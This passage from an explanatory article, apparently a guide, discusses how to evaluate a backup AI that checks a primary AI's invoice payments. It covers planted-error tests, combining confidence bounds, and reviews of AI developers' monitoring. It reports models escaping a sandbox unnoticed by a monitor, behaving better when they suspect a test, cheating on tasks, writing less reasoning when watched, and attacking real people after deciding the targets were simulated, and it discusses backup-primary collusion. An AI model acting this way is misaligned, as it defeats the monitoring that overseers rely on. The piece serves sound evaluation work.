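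The remaining excess is only on part-paid invoices, where the systems fail together 75 times instead of the expected 56. The backup misses half of the primary's errors there but only 30% of the planted ones. Certain part-paid invoices may cause both systems to fail, or the planted errors may be easier to spot. The testers can find out by planting the primary's typical mistake, paying the full balance instead of an instalment, in part-paid invoices that it handled correctly. If the backup's miss rate on these rises to 50%, the original planted errors were too easy to spot.

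The 40% figure also assumes that part-paid invoices cause the same share of the primary's errors in real work as in the test.

### When either model changes

The company can easily test a new version of the backup by running it on the saved payments. It should hide some of those payments from the people improving the backup, or the backup may end up good at only the cases they have seen.

A new primary makes different errors, so the company has to collect a new sample of them. If it errs a tenth as often, the same 4,000 invoices would produce only 20 errors. If the backup missed eight of them, its miss rate would still be 40%, but the confidence interval would run from roughly 20% to 60%.

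A more capable primary may also be harder to catch. The UK government's AI Security Institute had models try to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 made succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model was a pre-release version without its usual safeguards, and it refused to try in 64% of runs. Attempts that needed the most complicated actions almost always set off the alarm.

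### How planted errors can mislead

A large test on planted errors can give a very precise estimate of the wrong quantity. In the worked test, the backup misses 190 of 3,800 planted errors, which gives a confidence interval of 4.3% to 5.7% for its miss rate, but its true miss rate on the primary's own errors is 40%.

The way testers make the errors can affect the result as much as the backup itself. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) found that one monitor missed from 0.2% to 23% of successful synthetic attacks, depending on how the testers had generated them. If a false block costs $20, the invoice company would lose 8 cents per payment at a miss rate of 0.2% and 10.3 cents at 23%. Whether the company installed the backup would therefore depend on which errors the testers planted.

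AISI considers it an unsolved problem to show that synthetic attacks are representative of real ones. But a few real errors can be enough to show that they are not. Suppose a backup misses 5% of planted errors. If it missed real errors at the same rate, it would have only about a one in 1,000 chance of missing four or more out of ten. A company that sees that many misses should stop relying on the planted-error rate, even if it was measured on thousands of cases.

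### Combining two uncertain claims

Bad payments get through both systems at a rate of f × m, but the company has only estimates of f and m, and each could be wrong.

Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) developed a way to combine confidence claims about a complex channel and a simple one that may be free of faults. Zhao and colleagues later extended it. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that the complex channel fails on no more than one demand in 1,000, and 95% confident that the simple one has no more than a 1% chance of containing a fault. The assessor multiplies the two bounds to get one in 100,000 and adds the two 5% doubts to get 10%, and so can be at least 90% confident that the pair fails on no more than one demand in 100,000.

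The assessor adds the two doubts together because, in the worst case, the two claims are never wrong at the same time. This way, the assessor doesn't need to know whether a reason to doubt one claim is also a reason to doubt the other, which is very hard to judge. Adding the doubts lowers the assessor's confidence only slightly here, to 90% instead of the 90.25% it would be if the doubts were independent.

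The same rule works for the invoices. If the company finds ten errors in 100,000 payments, it can be 95% confident that the primary's true error rate is no more than 17 in 100,000. It can also be 95% confident, from the 80 misses in 200, that the conditional miss rate is no more than 46%. It can then be at least 90% confident that no more than about eight bad payments in 100,000 get through, twice the best estimate of four.

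A confidence of 90% may be enough for processing invoices, but not where a failure could cause a disaster, because the rule puts no limit on the failure rate if a claim is wrong. If there is a 5% chance that both claims are wrong together, and the pair would then fail on every demand, its average failure rate is about 5%, and the one in 100,000 adds almost nothing to that.

Testing cannot reduce the doubt enough when the target failure rate is extremely low. Zhao and colleagues cite two such targets. US rules for flight-critical airliner systems require less than one failure in a billion hours, and the designers of the British version of the EPR reactor claimed one failure in a billion demands for its combined safety systems. By the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets the airliner target would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

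A long run of successes is also poor evidence that a channel has no faults, because the channel might have a fault too rare to appear in the tests. In earlier work, Zhao and colleagues found that, under the most cautious assumptions, even an endless run of successes would not make an assessor more confident that a channel has no faults.

### When a model suspects a test

A backup that misreads part-paid invoices in real use will probably misread them in a test too. Collusion is harder to test for, because a backup that would normally approve a payment it knows to be wrong may block it if it suspects that somebody is checking. Adding more test cases would then only measure more precisely how it behaves when it suspects a check.

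Current models often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The technical report behind that article, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

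A model can suspect it is being tested without changing what it does. In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, awareness of being tested appeared to shape a choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The blogger cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

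In a small experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but the earlier Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

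A shift of that size would matter a lot for a backup, although cheating on a task is not collusion. Suppose a backup detects 90% of the primary's errors, but lets through 7% of the detected errors in a test and 34% in real use. Its conditional miss rate would be 16% in the test and 41% in real use. If a false block costs $5, the company would expect to lose 3.6 cents per payment based on the test, but would actually lose 6.1 cents.

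Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model frequently decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A backup that believes a supplier was invented for a test might likewise see no harm in a bad payment. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model thought nothing was real.

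Reading a model's written reasoning can reveal a motive that its verdict doesn't show, but this is becoming less dependable. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. For earlier models, the limit was about six minutes. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. Deciding to approve a colleague's bad payment takes far less thought than those maths problems, so a backup might do it without leaving any trace in its written reasoning.

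The invoice company could copy peralice's method by giving the backup the same wrong payments with and without a hint that it is being tested. A large gap between the results would be a clear warning, but a small gap would prove less, because a model that nearly always suspects a test may suspect one even without the hint. Real errors that turn up later in supplier statements are better evidence, since the backup judged those payments during its ordinary work.

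### METR's review of Anthropic's monitoring

AI developers face the same problem when they judge the monitors that watch their own agents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. The argument relies on several claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm. The report lists as one limitation that the models may suspect they are being tested more often than Anthropic believes.

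In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed in October that the risk was probably low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

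A low total risk therefore doesn't show that the backup is good. The invoice company's losses could be small because it lets its primary AI make only small payments. If it raised the limit tenfold, the loss from missed errors could also rise tenfold, even if the backup still missed the same share of errors. Anthropic's risk could likewise rise if its next models are more capable and its monitoring stays the same.

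The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose that outside evaluators work inside AI companies and test specific claims about their monitors. Besides asking whether a monitor would detect a rogue agent, the evaluators would check that monitors cover every place where the company uses agents. Coverage is easy to overlook in a test that only measures accuracy. A backup that misses 5% of the errors it sees, but sees only 80% of them, has a conditional miss rate of 24%.
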